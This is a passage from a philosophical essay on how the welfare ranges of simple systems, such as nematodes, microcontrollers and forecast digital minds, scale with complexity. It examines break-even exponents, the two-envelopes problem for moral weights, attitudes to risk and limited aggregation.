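The table collects these figures. The memory sizes for the two kinds of software are assumptions, and the break-even exponents assume that every system is certainly sentient.

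| What to count | Number per human | Measure of complexity | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-device thermostats | 0.44 | Any | Below 0 |
| Java Virtual Machines | 9 | 100 megabytes each; one bit = one synapse | 0.16 |
| Microcontrollers | 39 | 128 kilobytes each; one bit = one synapse | 0.18 |
| SQLite databases | 124 | 100 kilobytes each; one bit = one synapse | 0.24 |
| Transistors | 1.6 × 10¹² | One transistor = one synapse | 0.83 |
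| Transistors | 1.6 × 10¹² | One transistor = one neuron | 1.12 |

Every whole device and program in the table has a break-even exponent far below those of soil animals. Doubt about their sentience is enough to stop them from dominating, even without a scaling law. There are 39 microcontrollers per person, so if the chance that they are sentient is below one in 39, they weigh less than humanity even on the equality view. For nematodes, the chance would have to be below one in 60 billion.

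A broader count of chips would not change this much. The processor designer Arm says its customers have shipped more than 350 billion chips based on its designs, similar to the assumed number of microcontrollers. TechInsights' *Total IC Shipments Forecast to Decline 4% in 2023* (2023) forecast that manufacturers would ship 391 billion integrated circuits of all kinds that year. If they shipped that many every year for ten years, and each chip had the memory of a typical microcontroller, the break-even exponent would be 0.31.

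Transistors are the exception. They come close to the soil animals if each is equivalent to a neuron, because humanity has only about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons. But a single transistor neither senses nor controls anything, so the case for its sentience is much weaker than the case for a thermostat's.

### Forecasts of more complex digital minds

The AI systems that people are most likely to treat as having feelings are much more complex than thermostats. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many of them there will be. He defines a digital mind by five observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, general intelligence, and the abilities to interact with an environment and to learn and develop. A system doesn't need all five, and having them doesn't guarantee that it feels anything.

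One of Shiller's two methods estimates how many people will want products such as virtual friends, AI colleagues and robot pets. His median forecast is about 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The upper end of his 95 per cent range for 2050 is 91 billion. His other method starts from the supply of AI chips and gives 284 billion minds in 2050 if chip supply grows quickly and 0.1 per cent of the chips' computing power goes to digital minds.

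At his median, there would be only one digital mind for every six people alive today, so they could outweigh humanity only if they had wider welfare ranges than humans. In the case with 284 billion digital minds, there would be about 35 per person. The benchmark for that calculation is a language model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. If a parameter is equivalent to a synapse, the break-even exponent is 0.31. If digital minds used all the computing power instead of 0.1 per cent of it, there would be a thousand times as many and the exponent would rise to 0.92. That exponent is higher than the one for microcontrollers partly because the models are more complex.

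Shiller also scores how strongly a system qualifies as a digital mind. Each trait gets 1 to 3 points, and the score is the square of the total. He explains that the traits reinforce each other, as when greater intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its goals. Squaring the total hardly reduces the weight of simpler minds, even though it resembles a scaling law with an exponent of 2, because the total only ranges from 5 to 15 and the highest score is just nine times the lowest. A steep exponent makes little difference if the measure of complexity barely varies. The score also isn't an estimate of how much a system can feel.

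The forecast leaves out almost all simple systems, such as thermostats, because they have no personality or general intelligence. Shiller thinks specialised tools without these traits may do much of the work that AI takes over. He also leaves out digital minds that people create but never really use, such as the nine AI therapists someone tries before choosing a tenth, or a million military drones that nobody switches on. He counts a mind that is active only part of the time as a whole individual, although he also gives weighted figures. He expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week, so only about one in 28 would be active at any moment.

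### Dividing a fixed amount of hardware

People deciding what to build can choose how large each system is as well as how many to make. Suppose they have a fixed amount of hardware, B, and divide it into systems of size k. They get B ÷ k systems, each with a welfare range proportional to k^α, so the total is:

(B ÷ k) × k^α = B·k^(α−1)

If the exponent is below 1, k^(α−1) gets larger as k gets smaller, so total welfare is highest when the systems are smallest. At an exponent of 0.5, for example, halving the size of each system doubles their number and reduces each one's range by only 29 per cent, so the total is about 1.4 times as large. If the exponent is above 1, total welfare is highest when the systems are largest. If it is exactly 1, total welfare depends only on the total amount of hardware.

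This result applies to any machine that could have been built larger or smaller, regardless of how many machines exist today. Anyone who wants to maximise total welfare has a reason to build vast numbers of tiny minds if they believe that welfare grows less than proportionally with size. Many of the reasons for expecting welfare to grow this slowly, such as redundancy in large brains, would therefore support making minds small.

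The smallest possible systems don't necessarily give the largest expected total welfare if they are less likely to be sentient. Suppose the probability of sentience is proportional to k^β. The expected total is then B·k^(α+β−1), which is higher for smaller systems only if α + β is less than 1. If halving a system's size also halves its chance of being sentient, β is 1, and larger systems give a higher expected total for any positive α. If sentience instead requires a minimum size and α is below 1, the total is largest for systems just above that size. The number of systems may also be limited in practice, because each needs its own connections and power supply.

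A system's welfare range is fixed once it is built, but its builders can always make more copies. At an exponent of 1, with a bit of memory equivalent to a synapse, matching humanity would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ microcontrollers. Making that many at the 2021 rate would take almost 150 million years. At an exponent of 0.5, making enough would take about 6,200 years. Production could increase, though. The estimate that Laws reports for transistors more than quadrupled, from 2.9 × 10²¹ in 2014 to 1.3 × 10²² in 2018. If each transistor were sentient and equivalent to a neuron, and welfare rose with the square of complexity, matching humanity would take 6 × 10³¹ transistors. Growth at the same pace would reach that number in about 60 years, but physical and economic limits might well stop it much earlier.

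### What counts as one system

All these figures depend on where one system ends and another begins. A smartphone might hold hundreds of SQLite databases, so counting phones gives about 4 billion systems, or one for every two people, while counting databases gives more than a hundred per person. Shiller describes a single AI model, running on one group of processors, that generates the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. He counts a hundred digital minds because he defines individuals by their relationships with users, whereas someone counting the hardware would find only one.

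The table shows how much this matters by dividing the 312 billion microcontrollers from earlier in four ways. The second row counts each 32-bit block of memory as a separate system, since such a block could hold one number for a minimal learning program. The last row treats all the devices as a single network, although most of them aren't connected to each other.

| What counts as one system | Number of systems | Weight at exponent 0.5 | Weight at exponent 1 | Weight at exponent 2 |
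|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit of memory | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻²² |
| One 32-bit block | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.3 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| One microcontroller | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.002 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| All of them together | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The weights are fractions of humanity's and assume that the systems are certainly sentient. At an exponent of 0.5, the machines outweigh humanity if each bit is a system, but have about three billionths of its weight if they form a single network. At an exponent of 1, the machines' weight is the same in every row, because their total memory is the same however we divide them. The break-even exponent also depends on the division, rising from 0.18 for whole microcontrollers to 0.51 for single bits. The single network would have about 545 times the complexity of a human brain, so a higher exponent would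 increase its weight, and it would outweigh humanity at exponents above about 3.6.

Choosing the right row requires a theory of which physical things have minds. We can count chips from a manufacturer's sales figures, but the count doesn't show whether a bit, a block of memory or a chip could have its own experiences. Most theories would rule out a single bit. They are less clear about a small circuit that senses and controls something, and one chip might contain many such circuits.

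The same choice applies to humans. If the circuits inside a brain also count as separate systems, as in the containment argument, humanity has more weight than the tables suggest. A human brain has as many neurons as about 358 million nematodes, but there are 60 billion soil nematodes per person. Even if every nematode-sized group of neurons in a brain were as sentient as a worm, nematodes could still outweigh humanity by almost 169 to one if they had wide enough welfare ranges. For bacteria, the comparable units are the roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body. Soil bacteria and archaea outnumber the cells of all humans by more than a million to one.

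## What uncertainty about the scaling law does to the answer

Hardly anyone can be certain of a scaling law, so the expected weight of simple systems is an average across every law a person takes seriously. If the human range is the unit, the law that gives simple systems the most weight usually determines that average, even when it is one of the less likely laws. If welfare rises with the square of complexity, all the world's soil nematodes together have less than a millionth of humanity's weight. But someone who favors that law and gives some credence to a flatter one could still find that simple systems outweigh humanity in expectation.

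### Why a probable steep law may not help

Suppose someone has a credence of 10 per cent in the equality view, on which a nematode has the full human range, and 90 per cent in an exponent of 2. A human has about 3.6 × 10⁸ times as many neurons as a nematode, so the steep law gives a nematode a range of about 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. If nematodes are certainly sentient, then:

expected weight of a nematode = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 0.1

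There are about 6 × 10¹⁰ soil nematodes per human, and in this person's expected total they outweigh humanity by six billion to one. The person is 90 per cent confident in a law on which humanity outweighs the nematodes by two million to one, but that confidence has almost no effect on the total.

Raising the exponent from 2 to 20 wouldn't stop nematodes from dominating, because the second term is already close to zero. The credence in equality would have to fall below about 2 in 10¹¹, and few people can be that sure of anything about other minds. Even after allowing for doubt about sentience, using the 6.8 per cent probability that Grilo quotes for nematodes, they would outweigh humanity by about 400 million to one.

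The result doesn't depend on exact equality. If someone spreads their credence evenly over all exponents from 0 to 2, the expected weight of a nematode is about 1 ÷ (2 ln K), or 0.025 of a human's, where K is again how many times more complex a human is. The average exponent, 1, would give a nematode only about three billionths of a human's weight. An exponent of 0.19 would give it the same weight as the expected value.

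The choice of law also matters for decisions about real charities. In the discussion under Buhler's essay, Grilo compared a programme for slaughtering farmed shrimp more humanely with the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. He estimated that the shrimp programme does 1.68 million times as much good per dollar if the exponent is 0, and 1.68 millionths as much if it is 2. With an exponent of 1, it would do about 1.68 times as much. Someone who gave each exponent a one-third probability would conclude that the shrimp programme does 560,000 times as much good per dollar on average, almost entirely because of the exponent of 0.

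### The same beliefs with the worm as the unit

These calculations fix the human range at 1 and ask how much a nematode is worth. We can instead fix the nematode's range at 1 and ask how much a human is worth. Under equality a human is worth one nematode, and under an exponent of 2 a human is worth about 1.3 × 10¹⁷:

expected weight of a human = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.3 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷

After we divide by the 6 × 10¹⁰ nematodes per human, humanity now outweighs nematodes by about two million to one. This change comes entirely from the unit, because the credences and the human-to-nematode ratio under each law are the same as before.

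The reversal happens because averaging ratios and then inverting the result gives a different number from inverting each ratio first and then averaging. If a chicken is equally likely to be worth one human or a hundredth of a human, it is worth 0.505 humans on average. Under the same assumption, a human is equally likely to be worth one chicken or a hundred, which averages to 50.5 chickens rather than the roughly two we get by inverting 0.505.

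| Credence in equality (the rest in an exponent of 2) | Winner with the human range as the unit | Winner with the nematode range as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Nematodes, by 6 × 10¹⁰ | Humanity, by 21,000 |
| 10% | Nematodes, by 6 × 10⁹ | Humanity, by 2 million |
| One in a million | Nematodes, by 60,000 | Humanity, by 2 million |
| One in 10¹² | Humanity, by 17 | Humanity, by 2 million |

With the nematode as the unit, humanity loses only if the credence in the steep law is below about one in two million.

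Brian Tomasik discusses this reversal in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He credits DanielLC with pointing it out to him in 2009 and Carl Shulman with comparing it to the two-envelopes puzzle in 2013. In that puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as yours, an average of 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should switch. But after you switch, the same reasoning would favor switching back.

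If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, you are equally likely to gain or lose £10 by switching, so there is no reason to switch. The faulty argument uses the amount in your own envelope as its unit, and that unit is larger in the case where you lose by switching. Counting in pounds solves the puzzle, but it is difficult to find a similarly fixed unit for comparing welfare across different minds.

Using the nematode as the unit would favour humans, but Tomasik shows that if there is some chance that weight rises exponentially with the number of neurons, or faster still, that possibility then dominates the average. Under the more extreme laws, a person with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than everyone else would outweigh all other humans combined, and a minute chance of some astronomically larger mind would far outweigh even the largest-brained animals. If the human range is the unit instead,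 simpler minds can't receive such enormous weights unless they could feel far more than a person, as on Dewey's measure of pain.

### Whether there is a right unit

Tomasik thinks the answer depends on what kind of uncertainty we have. In his example, you can spare either two elephants or one human from pain. He uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and he gives equal credence to counting animals equally and to counting them by neurons. If the human counts as 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or ½, which averages 1.25, so you should help the elephants. If the two elephants together count as 1, the human is worth either ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so you should help the human.

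Now suppose you know exactly what you care about, such as the number of neurons firing per second in certain pleasure regions, and are choosing whether to create one human or two elephants. You have measured this in humans and called the result for one human 1. You haven't measured it in elephants, but you think two elephants together are equally likely to have ½ or 2. Creating the elephants then has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1 for creating the human. There is no paradox, because a unit means the same number of firing neurons in both cases.

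If you are instead unsure whether brain size should matter morally, you are comparing two value systems, and there is no fixed scale for comparing them. Multiplying every value in the size-based system by 1,000 leaves all its recommendations unchanged. But it changes the average across the two systems to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants, which reverses the original result. Tomasik concludes that people shouldn't average over moral weights when the disagreement is moral. He regards the weight of small brains as partly a moral choice, so the problem applies to much of the calculation in this section so far.

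One way to choose a scale is to give every moral view the same distance between its best and worst outcomes. Tomasik describes this "zero-one rule", which makes the elephants and the human exactly equal. For nematodes, the result follows whichever view seems more likely. Almost everything at stake belongs to the nematodes under equality and to humans under an exponent of 2. With the original credences, humanity therefore gets about 0.9 and the nematodes 0.1.

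Tomasik rejects a blanket use of this rule. Suppose someone is unsure whether only their own welfare matters or the welfare of all animals does. The rule would probably advise them to be selfish, because it is easier to raise their own welfare by a given share of its possible range than to raise all animals' welfare by the same share. He prefers to imagine a parliament where delegates for different moral views bargain and divide resources. With the credences above, the delegates for equality might get a tenth of the budget to spend on nematodes, but they wouldn't control the rest.

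Holden Karnofsky met the same problem in 2018 when he was deciding how Open Philanthropy should divide its money between people and animals. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St Jules, 2024) quotes his example. If the unit is one improved human life, a 10 per cent credence that chickens matter at least a hundredth as much as humans is enough to direct a great deal of money to chickens. If the unit is instead one improved chicken life, a 10 per cent credence that humans matter astronomically more has nearly the same effect as being certain of it. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive, because more value is at stake on the view that includes animals. But he had no principle for choosing it, and Open Philanthropy planned to give rival outlooks separate budgets rather than average them.

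St Jules argues that people know how bad suffering is from their own experience, which theories of suffering try to explain. If neuroscientists found that a human has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, nobody's headache would matter less. So he keeps the value of human suffering constant across theories and treats how much of the same thing other animals have as a factual question. He compares this to learning that ice is water, which doesn't change the importance of liquid water but shows that there is more water in the world than people thought.

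A nematode is also a poor unit because its weight might be zero. A human would be worth infinitely many nematodes if nematodes feel nothing, so any chance of that makes the average infinite or undefined. St Jules was very sceptical of such comparisons until December 2023, and credits Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver with the idea of starting from what people experience directly. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024), Shiller accepts that some ways of averaging are illegitimate but thinks that Rethink Priorities' method avoids the problem.

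An intelligent alien could use the same argument to fix its own range at 1, and might then reach the opposite conclusion about humans and aliens. St Jules accepts that agents could disagree in this way and thinks this is no worse than other moral disagreements. He is more concerned that humans may have more than one standard of value, such as the unpleasantness of a pain and the strength of a considered preference. If each is equally likely to matter half or twice as much as the other, the two-envelopes problem returns within a single person. He suggests calculating separately with each standard and combining the results with something like a moral parliament.

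Another difficulty is that it can be vague whether a creature has some capacity at all. *Gradations of moral weight*, listed in the same series by *Welfare and moral weights*, models this case. Suppose a nematode meets a loose standard of suffering but not a strict one, while a human meets both. If meeting the strict standard adds nothing, the two count equally. If it adds a million times as much as meeting the loose one, the nematode counts for about a millionth of a human. We could not learn which is right by discovering more about nematodes, and in 2026 St Jules himself called this "basically another two envelopes problem".

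His argument for the human unit works best when a scaling law is a claim about how strongly a nematode feels. A person's own pain is then the fixed point, and learning that the law is steep means learning that nematodes feel very little. But a law could also be steep because large brains contain many minds. If each of those minds, including the one that speaks, had the same range of feeling as a nematode, learning that the law is steep would raise the weight of humans and leave the nematode's unchanged. The calculation in which humanity outweighs nematodes would then be the right one. So it matters why someone believes in a large exponent, as well as how strongly.

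### How much credence equality deserves

If the human welfare range is the right unit, even a small credence that simple systems have equal ranges is enough for their numbers to dominate, and the dispute is then about that credence. Buhler, Shiller and Grilo argued about it in April 2026, in the discussion of small animals cited in earlier sections. Buhler held that both sides bear the burden of proof, because those who favour pigs over mealworms need an argument about welfare ranges as much as those who favour mealworms do.

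Shiller disagreed that anyone needs positive evidence of a wide range. He thought it enough to start from a reasonable probability that the range isn't too small and to find no significant evidence against it. He already held that a small brain is mainly evidence that an animal isn't sentient at all, so he thought it barely lowers that starting probability. Grilo gave an example in which one plausible model has a credence of 10 per cent and gives an animal 10 per cent of the human range. The animal's expected range is then at least 1 per cent of a human's, whatever the other models imply. Shiller said this was roughly what he meant, and added that views on which feeling depends on function need only be "in the running".

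Grilo objects that the credences are close to arbitrary. People who compare three models seldom give any of them less than about 3 per cent, however little they know, and that minimum can greatly affect an average. He imagines asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2, 20 or 200. If 60 per cent choose 2 and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average answer is 45.2. The correct answer is 2, and the sensible conclusion is that the children don't know.

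He proposes that credences in different hypotheses should vary about as widely as the weights those hypotheses imply. For possible ranges of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, he would choose credences of about 1, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, respectively. The expected range would then be about 10⁻²⁰, and all nematodes together would count for less than a billionth as much as humanity.

The gravity example shows that a guessed credence can produce a wildly wrong average. We know the children's large exponents are mistaken because physicists have measured gravity. Nobody has comparable measurements of feeling, so the example doesn't show that equality is mistaken here. Grilo's proposal also depends on which animal's range is fixed as the unit. With the human range fixed, equality gives nematodes the greatest weight and so gets the smallest credence. If the nematode range is fixed instead, an exponent of 2 makes a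 human worth 10¹⁷ nematodes, and the same proposal would give that steep law almost no credence. Grilo therefore needs a separate reason to distrust equality, and the one he gives is his intuition that a human the size of a galaxy would feel more than an ordinary one.

Buhler sided with neither of them. He agreed with Shiller that the available evidence shouldn't move anyone far from their starting point, but he doubted that ignorance justifies any precise starting point. Even treating all subjects alike assumes that we can tell where one subject ends and another begins. He proposed instead giving a species' range only as an interval, which means suspending judgement wherever the answer depends on the exact figure.

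For nematodes, this could mean allowing any credence in equality from 0 to 10 per cent and giving the rest to an exponent of 2. Their total weight could then be anything from half a millionth of humanity's to six billion times humanity's. Someone who accepts this range has no basis for saying whether nematodes outweigh humanity, but still has to act, and would need some other justification for continuing to put humans first.

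### Whether simplicity counts against a system twice

A nematode's small brain may make it both less likely to be sentient and less able to feel much if it is. We can multiply its probability of sentience by its welfare range without counting the same evidence twice, as long as the range is the one it would have if it were sentient. Similarly, a small company may be less likely than a large one to survive the year and may also earn less if it does. Its size lowers both figures, but multiplying its chance of survival by what it would earn if it survived still gives the right expected earnings.

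Another mistake is to estimate the probability of sentience and the range of feeling separately, as if they were independent. Suppose someone splits their credence evenly between two theories of feeling. Under the first theory, the strength of a feeling depends on its role in the system. A thermostat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient, but would have the full human range if it were. Under the second, feeling is a physical quantity that comes in tiny amounts. A thermostat has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient, but would have only 10⁻¹⁵ of the human range.

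Working through each theory in turn gives the correct expected weight:

0.5 × 10⁻⁹ × 1 + 0.5 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Averaging the probability of sentience and the welfare range across the two theories before multiplying them gives about 0.0005 and 0.5. Their product, 0.00025, is half a million times too high. If a thermostat turned out to be sentient, that would be strong evidence for the second theory, on which it feels almost nothing. The calculation should therefore use the credence someone would have in equality after learning that the system was sentient. In this example, that credence is about one in a million, even though the theory that supports equality started with even odds.

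The theories that most readily attribute experience to thermostats may also attribute the least to them, which gives some support to the reply that simple systems feel little. The support is weaker for nematodes and insects, whose nervous systems control a body. A theory based on function could quite plausibly attribute experience to them.

In June 2026, Grilo returned to the discussion with a formula that links an animal's welfare range to its probability of sentience. If the range were the probability raised to the fifth power, a 10 per cent probability would mean a range of 0.00001 and an expected weight of one millionth of a human's. He saw no clear reason for such a link, and Buhler called the relationship "very indeterminate". Even with this link, nematodes with a 6.8 per cent probability of sentience would together outweigh humanity by about 6,000 to one, and the power would have to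 be above 8 to reverse that. Grilo also said he now thought the probability of sentience for invertebrates may be much lower than 1 per cent. Buhler thinks the evidence rules out tiny probabilities for shrimp and ants but doesn't rule out very narrow ranges.

### Attitudes to risk

The calculations so far assume that the best choice is the one with the highest expected value. Someone might accept every credence and every range but still dislike staking everything on an unlikely possibility. Clatterbuck and Fischer (2024) discuss this issue in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience*, and Buhler cites them for the argument that aversion to risk or ambiguity may decisively undermine the case for prioritizing numerous small animals.

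*Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Hayley Clatterbuck's report for Rethink Priorities, compares two programmes in an example. One would raise the value of 100 million shrimp lives from −0.01 to 0 each if shrimp are sentient, which has a probability of 10 per cent. The other would raise the value of 1,000 human lives from 10 to 50 each. The expected gain is 100,000 for the shrimp programme and 40,000 for the human one.

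To represent people who are averse to bad outcomes, Clatterbuck starts from the worst possible outcome and multiplies each improvement on it by the square of its probability. If nobody acts, the worst outcome is that shrimp are sentient and suffering, which gives a total of −990,000. There is a 90 per cent chance that shrimp feel nothing, which makes the total a million higher. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so this improvement adds 810,000 instead of 900,000.

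Other people are averse to the risk of achieving nothing, and for them Clatterbuck applies the same rule to the difference an action makes. Helping shrimp has a 10 per cent chance of making a difference of a million. The rule squares that probability, from 0.1 to 0.01, so the shrimp programme scores 10,000, while the human programme still scores 40,000.

| Action | Expected value | With aversion to bad outcomes | Difference made, with aversion to achieving nothing |
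|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −90,000 | −180,000 | 0 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | −50,000 | −140,000 | 40,000 |

Aversion to bad outcomes therefore strengthens the case for shrimp, while aversion to achieving nothing reverses it. Someone averse to achieving nothing acts much like a person who thinks human welfare matters more than animal welfare, without having to believe that it does. But this aversion doesn't always favour humans. When Clatterbuck adds a programme for a million chickens with a 90 per cent chance of sentience, that programme beats the other two under both attitudes.

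We can apply the same squaring rule to the scaling law. Suppose we must choose between equal proportional improvements for all humans and for all soil nematodes. With a 10 per cent credence in equality, squaring reduces the nematodes' advantage from a factor of six billion to 600 million. Humans take priority only if the credence in equality is below about four in a million. This is a far easier condition to meet than the threshold of 2 in 10¹¹ without squaring, but someone who thinks equality has a serious chance of being true still won't meet it. For humans to take priority at a 10 per cent credence, the rule would have to use the eleventh power of the probability instead of its square.

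Aversion to bad outcomes gives a less definite answer for nematodes than for Clatterbuck's shrimp, because Grilo doesn't know whether most nematodes' lives are good or bad. If they are bad, the worst case is that nematodes feel a great deal, and aversion to bad outcomes gives even more reason to help them. If they are good, the case in which nematodes feel a great deal is one of the better ones, so the same aversion gives it less weight.

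Greaves and colleagues object that people who care about making a difference care about their own part in events rather than about how the world goes. Clatterbuck replies that one can care about making a difference for the world's sake. An action might greatly improve one of a thousand possible futures or modestly improve most of them, and she thinks the number of improved futures could matter in itself. Grilo's comparison with seat belts counts against this attitude. He calculates that driving ten kilometres in Britain without a seat belt has a one in 73 million chance of causing an extra death. People wear seat belts anyway, although the chance that a belt prevents a death on such a drive is millions of times smaller than the chance that shrimp are sentient.

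Someone who worries about achieving nothing could also spread their money across several kinds of animal. If shrimp, bees and three other groups each had an independent 10 per cent chance of sentience, the chance that at least one was sentient would be 41 per cent. Clatterbuck notes that the chances may not be independent, since sentience in one invertebrate could be evidence of sentience in others. A general scaling law would apply to all of them, so spreading money between nematodes and mites offers little protection against being wrong about the law.

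Ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to act on probabilities based on little evidence. Someone might give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads because they have watched a thousand flips, or because they know nothing about it. If they are ambiguity-averse, they might take a favourable bet in the first case but prefer a smaller, certain sum in the second. Clatterbuck doesn't offer a formal model of this attitude, but she thinks it supports either helping humans and other animals whose sentience is well established, or funding research on the doubtful ones. She applies it to the probability of sentience, but it seems to apply even more strongly to the exponent, because people's guesses about that rest on less evidence.

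These attitudes lead to different policies, so calling them all caution hides the disagreement. In *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare*, McAuliffe finds that aversion to bad outcomes favours wild animals because there are so many of them. Aversion to making no difference favours farmed animals, with some diversification, and ambiguity aversion favours farmed animals and basic research. Żuradzki, commenting on the framework for precaution in Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, also asks for forms of risk aversion to be distinguished more clearly, because they imply different policies.

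Clatterbuck suspects that a lack of basic research may explain much of the uncertainty about invertebrates, so an ambiguity-averse person could reduce it by supporting more research. Experiments can show whether a worm gives up food to avoid a shock, for example, and so change our estimate of the probability that it is sentient. It is much less clear what experiment would show whether its worst pain is as bad as a person's or a trillionth as bad. If Tomasik is right that part of the answer is a moral choice, research won't remove all of the uncertainty about the exponent.

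## Refusing to add tiny benefits, and applying the same rule to larger minds

Every calculation so far has added up small amounts of welfare, so a large enough population of simple systems could always outweigh a few complex ones. Some people reject this kind of addition and hold that no number of tiny benefits can outweigh one large benefit. If they are right, it doesn't matter how many thermostats there are, as long as each could feel only very little, and nobody would have to work out whether welfare ranges shrink faster than populations grow.

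### One life against many headaches

Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, asks whether benefits to such beings could ever outweigh saving a human life. A species with less than 0.1 per cent of the human welfare range would count as "low-welfare" in his sense. He measures the range over a whole life rather than at a time, so a very short life also makes it small. He first sets out the best argument he can find for always saving the human:

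1. The most anyone can do for a being is to raise it from the bottom of its welfare range to the top.
2. A low-welfare species has a tiny range compared with a human's.
3. So even the largest benefit to one of its members is tiny compared with saving a human life.
4. No number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to someone else that dwarfs each of them.
5. So no number of benefits to low-welfare species can outweigh saving a human life.

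Lohmar calls the fourth step "Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits". Its main support is a case about humans. If you can either save one person's life or spare other people a mild headache, it seems you should save the life, however many headaches you could prevent. But preventing enough cases of paralysis does seem more important than saving one life. The natural explanation is that paralysis, unlike a mild headache, is bad enough to be relevant when a life is at stake. Philosophers call this view limited aggregation. It holds that we should add up smaller harms only if each is serious enough compared with the largest harm at stake.

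Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics. About 64 per cent thought enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31 per cent thought neither could, and 4 per cent thought both could. The sample was not representative, but the intuition about headaches is common.

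Limited aggregation helps only if simple systems feel very little, and a low probability of sentience is no substitute for a small welfare range. A one-in-a-million risk of death is a tiny expected harm to each person. But if a billion people face it, about a thousand will die, and hardly anyone would call those deaths irrelevant. Similarly, someone with a 10 per cent credence in the equality view has that much credence that a nematode's pain can be as bad as a person's. If it can, the pain isn't tiny, and the rule gives no reason to ignore it.

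### A species that could feel far more than humans

Lohmar rejects the fourth step because it implies that benefits to humans would also be irrelevant if there were beings capable of far more welfare than us. Imagine a species whose members live so long, or feel so intensely, that even the best human life is tiny in comparison. Suppose that saving one of them does a million times as much good as the largest possible benefit to a human, and that the same resources could instead give that benefit to a billion humans. Helping the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total. But if tiny benefits are irrelevant, we should still save the one member of the other species, however many humans we could help instead.

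Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong. His claim is modest, since it allows that one such being might matter more than a million people. It is also less suspect than our judgements about insects, because people gain a lot from having absolute priority over insects but little from denying it to a species that, as far as anyone knows, doesn't exist.

One could reply that saving a human life is a large benefit in absolute terms, above some threshold that no benefit to an insect reaches. Lohmar calls this "suspiciously convenient and anthropocentric". Members of the larger species would presumably put the threshold at benefits that are large for them, which no human could receive. The same problem arises for the suggestion that some human goods are worth more than any amount of lesser goods, because the larger species might have goods worth more than any amount of ours.

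### Fairness, empathy and a test in two parts

Lohmar also gives a direct argument, based on fairness, that low-welfare species can sometimes come first. Money could nearly always go to saving human lives, so if human lives had absolute priority, nobody should ever spend money on low-welfare species, however much good it would do. It might even be wrong to take a minute to let a trapped bee out of a room, because the minutes saved by ignoring bees would add up to enough time to help a person. He compares such a priority to saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people, which would be unfair even if the disabled people's lives contained less welfare.

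In his argument from empathy, Lohmar considers the small creature's own position. Its greatest joy may be faint by human standards, but that joy is the best thing that can happen to the creature, and its short life is all it has. Lohmar admits that the creature may be unable to think about its life in this way. This makes the argument weaker for a thermostat than for a bee, because it is hard to imagine what would matter to a thermostat.

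Both arguments give us reason to compare a benefit with the most its recipient could have, but this can't be the only test. Suppose that sparing someone a headache does as much good as saving a bee's life. The headache is a much smaller part of what a human can feel than the bee's life is of what a bee can feel, so on this test alone we should let everyone on Earth have a headache to save one bee. Lohmar therefore proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough in either absolute or relative terms.

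| Many of these | Against one of these | Large enough in absolute terms? | Large enough in relative terms? | Can they outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human headaches | Human life | No | No | No |
| Human headaches | Bee's life | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human lives | Life of the larger species | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bees' lives | Human life | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of these answers fits most people's intuitions, but together they form a circle. Enough bees outweigh a human life, and a slightly larger number of headaches outweighs those bees, yet no number of headaches outweighs the life. Limited aggregation already has this problem when only humans are involved. Eggel and Martin, in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, give an example in which a thousand broken legs outweigh one case of paralysis and a million migraines outweigh the broken legs, but the migraines don't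 outweigh the paralysis. They accept David Lefkowitz's answer that we can expect a consistent ranking only among harms that are all relevant to each other. Lohmar's circle is harder to accept, because a headache and a bee's death are equally large harms in his example, yet only the bee's death counts against a human life.

The relative test also gives very simple systems an advantage. Suppose a program runs for one second and can feel only slightly good or slightly bad. Switching it from bad to good gives it everything it could ever have, so this benefit is relevant to a human life. Relieving a day-long human headache isn't, although the headache may be millions of times worse than the program's bad feeling. A few such programs need not outweigh a person, because the number needed still depends on the absolute size of the benefit, which depends on the scaling law.

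### A better test for limited aggregation

A defender of limited aggregation can answer Lohmar by giving up the idea that a claim's relevance depends only on its size. In Voorhoeve's version, we imagine being in each person's position and caring about our own interests as much as morality allows. The person's claim counts if we could then permissibly help ourselves rather than the stranger with the most at stake. For example, you may spend your own money to avoid becoming paralysed even if it could have saved a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

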